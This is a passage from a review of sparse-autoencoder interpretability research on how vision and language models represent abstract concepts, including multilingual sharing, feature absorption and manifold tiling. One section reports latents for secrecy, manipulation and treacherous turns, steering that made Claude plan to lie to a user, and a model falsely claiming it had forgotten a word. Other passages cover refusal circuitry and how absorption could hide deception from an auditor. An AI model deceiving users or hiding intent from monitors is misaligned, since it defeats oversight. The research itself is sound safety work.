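A latent can also be abstract without representing a high-level category. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on a smaller version of DINOv2 and calculated how much each latent contributed to linear classifiers for different tasks. Recognising objects used a wider range of latents than marking their outlines or estimating depth.

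For several animals, including rabbits, one of the three most important latents was what the paper calls an "Elsewhere" latent. The rabbit latent is active on patches that don't show the rabbit, but only if a rabbit is somewhere in the picture. When the researchers masked the rabbit, the latent's activity disappeared. No single patch determines whether the latent should be active, so its content is relational, even though the model was trained without language. The relation is simple, but the latent represents its result along a single direction.

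The classifier for "rabbit" is also a single direction. The SAE splits it into a latent for the animal, others for its parts, and the Elsewhere latent. So the number of latents a concept uses depends partly on how the dictionary divides it, as with the coloured shapes that an SAE could store as six latents or nine.

Fel and colleagues suspect that concepts are better described as regions than as directions. Each attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the model adds the outputs of different heads. They therefore propose that an activation is a sum of positions within bounded regions, for example near "rabbit" among animals, near "brown" among colours and near "fluffy" among textures. On this view, a concept is closeness to a typical example, and moving too far along a direction leaves the region where the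 concept applies. They present this as a hypothesis with some supporting signs. If it is right, it limits how far steering can usefully push an activation along a direction, for concrete and abstract concepts alike.

### Depth, size and training signal

Both the trend from colours to categories and the rise in the alignment of shape in DINOv3 appear within single networks, as layers get deeper. Bau and colleagues also found more detectors in deeper architectures, but those networks differed in other ways. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer gave it many more detectors, but widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

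Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested the effect of size more directly. They compared nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new pictures activated it more. Across more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, they chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger models nor larger datasets helped, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, a network from 2014.

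The 80% also came from an easy version of the test, in which the two new pictures were the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. When the researchers used slightly less extreme pictures for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply.

This experiment measures whether people can predict a unit's responses, not how abstract the unit is. A unit for red and a unit for royalty could get the same score. It also tested only single units, so it would miss a concept that larger models represent along some other direction. The result therefore gives no reason to think that abstraction stops increasing with model size, but it does show that a larger model's concepts won't necessarily be easy for people to find.

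SAE results suggest that looking beyond single neurons makes a large difference. In a large CLIP transformer, Pach and colleagues found that the original neurons all had monosemanticity scores of about 0.01. In an SAE with no more latents than the layer had neurons, about 90% of the latents scored higher. The comparison is a little unfair, since an ordinary neuron has some value on every picture and the score is higher for units that are active on few. Average scores also rose with depth, from 0.04 at layer 11 to 0.20 at layer 22 for one SAE design.

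The training signal has a clearer effect than size. Bau and colleagues compared versions of AlexNet trained on different tasks and found that the detectors changed with the task. A network that learned to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour. Zimmermann and colleagues found that units became clearly easier to interpret in later layers only in the two CLIP models. They suggest that large datasets might be the reason, but CLIP was also trained on captions, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

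### Does language supply the social concepts?

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that training with captions leads vision models to learn more abstract features. They trained SAEs of the same size on CLIP, which learns from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone, using the same ImageNet pictures. One CLIP latent responds to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. Another responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. The DINOv2 latent closest to "Brazil" responded to some Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps. For accidents, DINOv2 had separate latents for visual details such as crumpled metal.

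Training on captions gives good reason to expect this. A photograph of a wrecked plane and a cartoon of a car crash have few shapes or colours in common, but both may have "crash" in their captions. In terms of Yang and colleagues' theory, captions give the network a target that changes little between visual styles, which should make the concept's direction more consistent. DINOv2's training has no comparable signal that the two pictures belong together.

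The evidence is still thin. Stevens and colleagues picked their examples by hand, each time starting from a CLIP latent and looking for its match in DINOv2. Starting from DINOv2 might have turned up concepts that CLIP lacks. The two models also learned from different images, and CLIP's came from the internet, where flags, celebrities and accidents are common. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an average of about five active features per image for CLIP, compared with eight for I-JEPA and nine for DINOv2, neither of which learned from text. CLIP's lower count could mean that it has fewer and broader concepts, or that it discards more visual detail.

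Some abstraction clearly doesn't need language. DINOv2 groups woodwind instruments together, and Fel and colleagues found hundreds of latents for properties of a whole picture, such as its lighting, motion blur or artistic style. These are all visible properties. "Accident", "Brazil" and most mental states depend much more on what people know and say about a picture. To find out how much captions contribute, one would have to train the same architecture on the same pictures with and without captions, then search both models for the same social concepts.

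## Language models across depth and scale

Captions may help a vision model group a photograph of a crash with a cartoon of one, but a language model has to connect different expressions of the same idea using text alone. Translation is a convenient way to test whether it does. "The dog is asleep" and "Le chien dort" share no words, so a latent that responds to both must depend on something other than spelling. Researchers have used translations to find out at what depth a model's representations are most invariant, and whether invariance increases with model size.

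### Comparing a text with its translation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder, which is related to the SAE, predicts the output of a block of neurons from the block's input. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later block, so researchers can trace which latents influence which others. This transcoder had 30 million latents across all layers.

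To measure how much different languages share, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each text and layer, they listed the latents active anywhere in the text. The overlap between two texts is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Bau and colleagues used the same kind of ratio for areas of a picture.

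If an English paragraph and its French translation shared 60 of 120 latents, their overlap would be 0.5. Some latents would be shared whatever the texts were about, so the researchers also compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If an unrelated pair shared 20 of 160 latents, its overlap would be 0.125, and only the overlap above that level would reflect shared meaning.

Latents in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were much more often shared across languages. This fits what the layers have to do. Early layers have to assemble tokens, which are often fragments of words, into the words of a particular language. The last layers have to choose the next token, which usually belongs to a particular language too. The linear theory of Yang and colleagues has no such peak in sharing, because in it every layer moves alignment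 in the same direction, towards the alignment of the targets.

Feature overlap between languages was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does.

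Researchers at Anthropic later noticed that overlap rises with the length of the text. Longer texts give latents more chances to activate by accident, which could have explained the rise, so the researchers compared the first sentences of English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. The last sentences overlapped more than the first in translated pairs, but less in unrelated pairs. Accidental activity should not produce that pattern, so the researchers think the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text, though they call the work preliminary.

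Overlap alone doesn't show that the model uses the shared latents, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing them. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, while suppressing the latents for antonyms and activating latents for synonyms taken from an English prompt. Each time, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or change the output language, while leaving the rest of the computation intact. So the model represents the operation, the word and the language separately enough to change one at a time.

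These results have limits. The synonym latents had to be raised to six times their natural activity, although this is much closer to natural size than the steering vectors that Shih and colleagues tested. Of the 27 latents in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified diagram of the computation for all three. English also has a privileged position, because the multilingual latents connect more strongly to English output words. The method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

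Shared latents also occur outside translation. One latent in Haiku is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. It is also active just before the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this latent with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The citation does not look like a sum, so the latent is invariant to a very large change of form. It also represents the result of a relation between two numbers, one of which, 1959, does not appear in the citation.

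### Is the peak always in the middle?

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether the shared middle layers depend on having mostly English training data. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and scored how evenly each latent's activity was spread across the five:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l$$

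Here *p<sub>l</sub>* is the share of the latent's activity in language *l*. A latent active only in Arabic scores 0, one equally active in two languages scores about 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. Average scores rose towards the middle layers and then fell, whether English made up 90% or 20% of the data. In a model trained without English, average scores peaked at layers 5 and 6, so the shared representation can't simply be an English representation.

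The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, but in a four-layer model all the layers had similar scores. The paper suggests that a model must reach a minimum size before the pattern emerges. But the four-layer models were also trained on translated short stories instead of web text, so depth may not be the only cause.

Similar evidence comes from larger models. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) examined mixture-of-experts models, including the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each layer of these models has many separate blocks of neurons and sends each token through only a few of them. The overlap between the blocks used for English and those used for other languages was moderate in early layers, highest in the middle and close to zero in the deepest layers. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*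 (2026) cites earlier studies in which the representations of sentences with the same meaning converge in the middle layers, then separate again as the model prepares its output.

The main counter-evidence comes from *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026). Bogdanov and Huang gave five models school mathematics problems in six languages, and kept only the problems a model solved correctly in all six. Their SAEs allow 128 active latents per token, and they measured the share of these that was active in two languages on the same problem.

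| Model | Layers studied | Latents shared between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16–26 | Both Qwen models rise with depth, from 11–15% to 50–62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21–34 | As above |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15–30 | 87–96% throughout |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11–27 | 4–6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–20 | 1–17% |

In the Qwen models, sharing kept rising through the later layers, possibly because Bogdanov and Huang looked at the last part of the reasoning, just before the answer. The answer is a number in the same format in every language, so the last layers don't have to return to a specific language as much. The mixture-of-experts study used the same collection of problems but found almost no overlap in the deep layers of its Qwen model, so how sharing changes with depth seems to depend heavily on what one measures.

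Bogdanov and Huang conclude that architecture matters more than scale for sharing, but part of the difference between models may come from the SAEs. The dictionaries for Llama and Phi were the largest, and they had the least training data because these models solved only about 60 problems in all six languages. That can't explain the gap between Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, whose dictionaries were the same size.

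They also tested whether shared latents have the same function across languages, by copying their values from one language into another and measuring how much the model's next-word predictions changed. A second type of SAE, trained to respond similarly to the same problem in every language, made the languages look more alike at nearly every layer of every model. With this SAE, copying also changed the predictions less at all 25 layers tested in the Qwen models, but at none of the 16 tested in Gemma. Two languages can therefore activate the same latents without those latents being interchangeable.

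Grammar is a more specific example of sharing. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied properties such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages, at the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained a probe for each property in each language, then found the 32 SAE latents that most influenced the probe. For some properties, the overlap between languages reached 50%. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

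Switching off every latent that was influential in at least two languages reduced the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these latents still reduced accuracy to 64%. The probes therefore relied mostly on a small number of broad latents, even though Llama and the SAEs had learned mostly from English text.

Surface form still matters inside these models. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that the latents and neurons associated with particular languages follow the writing system more than the grammar. This is compatible with the other results, because units chosen for their link to particular languages are the least likely to be abstract.

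### Following latents from layer to layer

If the middle layers hold more abstract latents, earlier layers must build them. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared the latents of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 small, an older 12-layer model. They counted a latent as passed on if its activity correlated at 0.95 or higher with that of a latent in the next layer. More than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each step, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers.

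Some new latents resembled logical combinations of earlier ones. A latent for Estonia in layer 2 worked like an "and", which made it narrower than its inputs. It was almost never active unless two latents in layer 1 were both active, one for places in the Baltic region and the other for place names, especially Estonian ones. Other latents worked like an "or" and were broader than their inputs. One for the word "Life" was active in nearly every case where either of two earlier latents was active, one for organisations with "Life" in their names and the other for terms such as "Half-Life".

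Latents can also become more specialised with depth. One in layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related latent in layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. The earlier latent covers more subjects, probably because it responds to the word itself, so it is broad but not very abstract. All these links are correlations, and the researchers' tests found that they are often, but not always, causal.

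In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) instead matched latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the origins of latents were unstable up to about layer 5 and fairly stable from layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, more and more latents came directly from the previous layer, and after layer 18 fewer new ones appeared. Removing the best-matching earlier latent switched off the later one more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest matches.

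This need not contradict the rapid turnover in the later layers of GPT-2. The models are different, and a latent can keep roughly the same direction while its activity changes enough to fail a strict correlation test.

### Broad latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because they expected to find abstract features there. Their results therefore show how abstract that layer's features can be, but not that they are more abstract than those in other layers. The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million that were.

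Most latents did not correspond to a neuron. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

Several latents respond both to examples of a concept and to discussion of it. One is active on code with security flaws, general discussion of such flaws, and pictures of people getting past security measures. Another is active on text about backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system) and on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. Code with a backdoor looks nothing like jewellery with a USB drive inside, but both contain a hidden means of access or recording.

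Steering showed that the model can use some of these directions. When Templeton and colleagues set the code-error latent to three times its maximum activity, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, the model responded to code with a real error by giving the output that the corrected code would have produced. When they also added another prompt symbol to the end of the input, the model rewrote the code without the mistake, although this result depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

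The most active latents do not always contribute most to a model's answer. The researchers gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and measured how much each latent contributed to the answer "sad". The two largest contributions came from latents for wanting to be alone and for sadness. The most active latents, excluding those that respond to the start of the text, included one for "be" in "want to be" and another for the word "alone". Someone who looked only at the most active latents would have underestimated how abstract the computation was.

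### Latents related to deception

Templeton and colleagues also found latents for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding time while hiding strength. When they set the secrecy latent to five times its maximum activation, the model's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

In another test, they asked the model to forget a word. A transformer can't do this on request, but the model replied that it had. Just before the reply, a latent for inner conflict and dilemmas was active. Setting this latent to twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Activating a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

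This shows that single directions can influence whether the model's answer is honest. It is weak evidence of a general direction for deception, because it involves one prompt and the latent represents conflict. The model may also have been playing along with an impossible request, without representing its reply as a lie.

Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such latents. They note that a model can represent lying, or be able to lie, without lying in practice, and that the training data contains many stories of betrayal. The texts that most activate the treacherous-turn latent include one about a company that changes its behaviour once a takeover is complete, and one about a prosecutor who breaks a promise after getting a confession. Such a latent can respond to betrayal as a subject without indicating whether the model is planning any. The researchers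 say it is more useful to ask when these latents activate.

They also tried to find the same concepts by subtracting average activations, using the few examples that had led them to the latents. They could not interpret the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected. Because they used so few examples, this result is weak evidence about probes trained on large datasets.

The latents for the more general concepts (secrecy, honesty, inner conflict and flattery) all came from the dictionary with 1 million latents, while those for treacherous turns and biological weapons came from the largest dictionary, with 34 million. The researchers chose these examples by hand, but the examples suggest that a concept can be abstract and still be easy for an SAE to find.

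### How a model could build a "harmful request" direction

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with either bleach or ammonia, but refuses to write one for using them together, because the mixture produces a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues traced the connections between latents in their transcoder to see how the model recognises harmful requests in general.

They found two connected groups of latents. Those in the first group respond to particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer hacking, and are active mostly on the kind of text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses large collections of documents. They feed into the second group, more general latents that respond to many kinds of harmful request, mostly in conversations between a user and an assistant. These general latents activate latents for refusing. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining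 text had very few refusal latents.

The researchers therefore suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning (the later stage that shapes the assistant's behaviour) combines them into a new abstraction "stitched together from concepts it had learned from pretraining". They inferred this from the finished model and did not follow its development during training.

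A simple calculation shows how such wiring could work. Let *w*, *f* and *d* be the activity of latents for weapons, fraud and drugs, each 0 when absent and 1 when fully present. A general latent could compute

$$h = \max(0,\; w + f + d - 0.5)$$

It is zero when all three are absent and positive when any one is fully present, so it works like a logical "or". The three subjects need to share only the response they call for, in this case a refusal. The same process could produce a general direction for deception if fine-tuning rewarded the same response to lies, bluffs and misleading omissions, though the direction would cover only the kinds of deception in the training examples.

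Lindsey and colleagues conclude that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier. On 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen latents consistently influenced refusals, and their directions fell loosely into several groups. Individual latents can still be very broad. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse, and it contributed more than any other latent to the word "cannot" when a user asked how to make methamphetamine.

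### Model size and dictionary size

A larger model may represent more abstract concepts, but a larger dictionary tends to divide the same model's concepts more finely. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to SAE training, which favours having few latents active at once. In Smith's example, a large dictionary therefore tends to give each coloured shape its own latent. The paper argues that this moves SAEs further from the basic constituents of meaning.

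Larger dictionaries also cover rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of getting its own latent when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents to have the same chance.

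Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The others may still be identifiable from combinations of broader latents. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" together specify New York City.

By this rule, broad concepts should be easier to find than narrow ones, since "animal" comes up more often than any one species. But the researchers tested only concepts with an unambiguous one-word name, whose frequency they could estimate by searching for the word. There is no comparable way to count how often deceptive intent occurs in a text, so the rule can't predict how large a dictionary would have to be to include a feature for it.

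The comparison between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the smaller model used two different dictionaries, because each model needs its own. If one dictionary divided concepts more finely than the other, part of the difference in overlap could come from the dictionaries instead of the models. Comparisons between models therefore need dictionaries with a similar level of detail. This is less of a concern for the peak in the middle layers, because it appears within single models and researchers have found it with several kinds of measurement.

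Evidence that larger models share more between languages is mixed. Haiku shared more than twice as much as the smaller model, but the two Qwen models gave similar results even though one has more than twice as many parameters. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which studied how models match verbs to their subjects in different languages, found no consistent relationship between a model's size and the similarity of its computations across languages. More accurate models did not necessarily share more either.

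Dividing concepts finely can also hide sharing. If a dictionary has one latent for "dog" in English and another for "chien" in French, the pair adds nothing to the overlap, even if their directions are almost parallel and later layers treat them the same way. Lindsey and colleagues therefore call the amount of generalisation they found a lower bound.

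## What sparse autoencoders split, absorb or miss

Dividing concepts finely could also make a model appear to have a ceiling on abstraction when it has none. Suppose researchers search a dictionary for "animal" and find only latents for dogs, horses and eels. The model may have no direction for animals in general, or it may have one that the SAE did not turn into a latent. SAEs are especially likely to lose general concepts because of how they learn.

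### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one latent splits into several in a larger dictionary, as with San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give a simple example from Google's Gemma 2 2B, where one SAE had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase l and a capital L. This does little harm, because adding the two latents together recovers the general concept "starts with L".

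Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general latent seems to work, but it fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover, and narrower latents activate instead. Chanin and colleagues show that the sparsity penalty (the part of SAE training that keeps activity low) encourages this when one feature implies another.

Let *a* be the direction for "animal" and *d* the direction for whatever sets dogs apart, both of length 1 and at right angles. Leaving aside what distinguishes other species, a horse produces the activation *a* and a dog produces *a* + *d*. An SAE can reconstruct both perfectly in two ways:

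| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the animal latent | *a* | *a* |
| Direction of the dog latent | *d* | *a* + *d* |
| Activity on a horse | animal 1, dog 0 | animal 1, dog 0 |
| Activity on a dog | animal 1, dog 1 | animal 0, dog 1 |

With absorption, the animal latent still writes along *a*, but it reads along *a* − *d*. That gives 1 for a horse and (*a* − *d*) · (*a* + *d*) = 1 − 1 = 0 for a dog. If 5% of inputs are dogs and 20% are other animals, the average total activity is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 with separate latents and 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 with absorption. The reconstructions are equally good, so training favours absorption. (Many SAEs require every latent's direction to have length 1. The dog latent then needs an activity of √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than 2.)

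Absorption also occurred in simulations. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only with a more general one, the general feature's latent did not activate if the specific feature was present. If the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general latent's activation fell from 1 to 0.67 when both features were present.

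Both columns of the table describe the same model, and a probe along *a* would give every dog a score of 1, so the gap comes from the dictionary and not from the model's concept of an animal. Absorption is mainly a problem for concepts at a high category level, because only a general concept has narrower ones that imply it. Deception could be one of these. If an SAE had latents for phishing emails, false alibis and bluffs at poker, its general deception latent might fail to activate on those cases, and an auditor who saw no activity could wrongly conclude that the text was honest.

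### First letters as a test case

Finding absorption in a real model requires a general property whose correct value is known for every input. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter, and for each letter they compared a linear probe with the SAE latent that best matched it. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. None of them identified first letters as well as the probes did.

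One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often a detector is right when it responds with how many cases it catches, was 0.81 out of a possible 1. But it did not activate on the word "short", which the model can spell. A latent for "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it was about five times as active on "short" as the S latent was on other words. It therefore added about as much of the S direction to the activation as the S latent did on those words.

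The researchers then removed the "short" latent's contribution, which reduced the model's preference for the answer S much more than removing any other latent's. When they first took the S component out of the latent's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the model was using the general S direction for "short", even though the dictionary's S latent did not contribute.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where one latent clearly dominates and the general latent does not activate at all. However, first letters are hardly abstract, and every word has exactly one. Whether a statement is a bluff is much less clear-cut, and the simulations suggest that absorption is weaker when the implication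 has exceptions.

### Dictionaries designed to keep general latents

A Matryoshka SAE, the nested design that gave mixed results on photographs of plants and animals, changes the incentive that causes absorption. Suppose its smallest dictionary contains the animal latent but not the dog latent. If the animal latent is inactive on a dog, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is the squared length of *a* + *d*, which is 2. If the latent is active, the error is 1. Absorption therefore raises the small dictionary's error, because that dictionary has to reconstruct dogs without the dog latent.

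Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such SAEs on the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with five nested dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents. They compared them with BatchTopK, a standard design that fixes the average number of active latents. With 40 latents active per token, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
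|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train, but on almost every measure they improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse. The researchers also trained SAEs on a small model of children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to "she", "girl" and girls' names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and still had separate ones for Lily and Sue.

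These gains show that some of the missing general concepts were in the model all along. The design may help less with a concept that is both abstract and rare. The smallest dictionary is trained to minimize average reconstruction error with 2,048 latents, and deceptive intent may be too uncommon in ordinary text to get its own latent.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use the order of the text to help an SAE learn high-level features. They argue that ordinary SAEs tend to find shallow patterns, such as "The" at the start of a sentence, because training treats each token as unrelated to its neighbours. A passage's meaning usually persists across many tokens, while its grammar changes from word to word. Their SAE therefore reserves 20% of its latents for high-level features and trains them to respond similarly to neighbouring tokens and differently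 to tokens from other texts. The other 80% can represent whatever is left.

In Gemma 2 2B, the temporal SAE's high-level latents changed less abruptly from token to token than the corresponding latents of a Matryoshka SAE (0.10 against 0.15 on the researchers' scale), and both SAEs explained the same amount of variance. Probes on the temporal SAE also identified a text's subject more accurately. The researchers then compared the replies that people had preferred and rejected in an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests. The temporal SAE latents found in this comparison were for subjects such as crime and violence, while the Matryoshka SAE latents included one for bicycle parts.

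A feature can change slowly without being abstract. "This text is about Charles Darwin" may hold for a whole page but is quite specific. Lying is more abstract, yet a lie can be as short as the word "no". The choice of tokens to compare also matters. When the researchers compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour, probes for which passage a token came from improved by 0.11, those for parts of speech got worse by 0.10, and those for subject hardly changed. A temporal SAE might therefore be better at finding a deceptive plan that lasts for a whole conversation than a single false answer.

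### Different dictionaries for the same model

If these choices determine which latents appear, a dictionary can't be a neutral list of the model's concepts. Bussmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, who doubled a dictionary's size and found that only about a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented something new. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

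Leask and colleagues also trained "meta-SAEs", which break down the directions of another SAE's latents as if they were activations. Many of those latents were combinations of several parts. Chanin and colleagues mention an "Einstein" latent that breaks down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A concept without its own latent may therefore still be a component of many other latents.

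Even latents that seem to match can differ in their effects. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that respond to a single word, which are the easiest to match between SAEs. They removed matching latents from different families of SAEs trained on the same model. In two families, this did lasting damage to the model's prediction of the word. In the third, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time. The researchers think the difference comes from how each family was trained. They expect latents for more complex concepts to be at least as unstable, which is plausible but untested.

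### Concepts that lie on curves

SAEs have a different problem with concepts such as the days of the week, whose activations lie on a circle. A latent's activity can't be negative, so an SAE needs several latents pointing in different directions to cover a circle. With four latents at right angles, a point halfway between two of them needs an activity of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. With *n* evenly spaced latents, the least total activity that can reconstruct such a point on a circle of radius 1 is

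$$\frac{1}{\cos(180^\circ/n)}$$

This is 1.08 for eight latents and 1.01 for 24. Every extra latent lowers the penalty a little, even though the circle is no more complicated. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points on a circle, which is a simple manifold (a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface). The latents did "tile" the circle in this way, each active on a short arc, and the total loss kept falling until there were dozens of them.

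Tiling could use up latents that might otherwise represent rarer concepts. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*<sup>1+α</sup>, and the error on a curved feature with *n* latents falls as 1/*n*<sup>β</sup>. If β is smaller than α, an SAE reduces its error more by continuing to tile common curved features than by adding rare features, so the number of features it finds grows more slowly than its dictionary. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

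Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs have this problem, because nobody has measured α or β for a language model. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre, as real activations might, the SAEs stopped tiling and the error levelled off early.

Tiling occurs in language models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues examined curved features for temperature, colour, years and days of the week in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). Moving an activation along the path between two neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model uses these shapes.

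All five SAE designs spread each shape over many overlapping latents, far more than its number of dimensions required. In principle, an SAE could represent such a shape with a few latents that are all active together and act as coordinates. Among the latents for years, some followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others followed the decade. There are many ways to cover the same curve with latents, which may be one reason two SAEs trained on the same model find different ones.

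The researchers partly undid this by grouping latents according to whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after adjusting for how often each one is active. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group for a fairly abstract property, epistemic uncertainty, which tracks how imprecise the measurements in a scientific text are. Comparing the latents' directions alone did not reveal the groups.

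When an SAE splits a concept into tiles, it has no single latent for the whole scale, but a single direction may still be able to read that scale. For example, if "cold", "mild" and "hot" lie on a gentle curve, a probe can rank them correctly with one weighted sum, as long as the curve doesn't turn back on itself along the probe's direction.

Larger dictionaries may not solve the problem. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (*The Geometric Wall*, 2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The shape of a layer's activations was a better predictor than the layer's depth alone of how quickly the SAE's error fell as its dictionary grew. They then trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes. The number of dimensions in which a shape varies determined how fast the error fell, and its curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary.

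The number of dimensions tends to be highest in the middle layers, where earlier studies also found that larger dictionaries bring little improvement. Many of the models discussed above share the most between languages in those layers. SAEs may therefore work worst in the layers where language models are most abstract.

### Harmful intent in user prompts

All of this suggests that an abstract property can have a good direction but no good latent. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a clear case when they tried to detect harmful user requests using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

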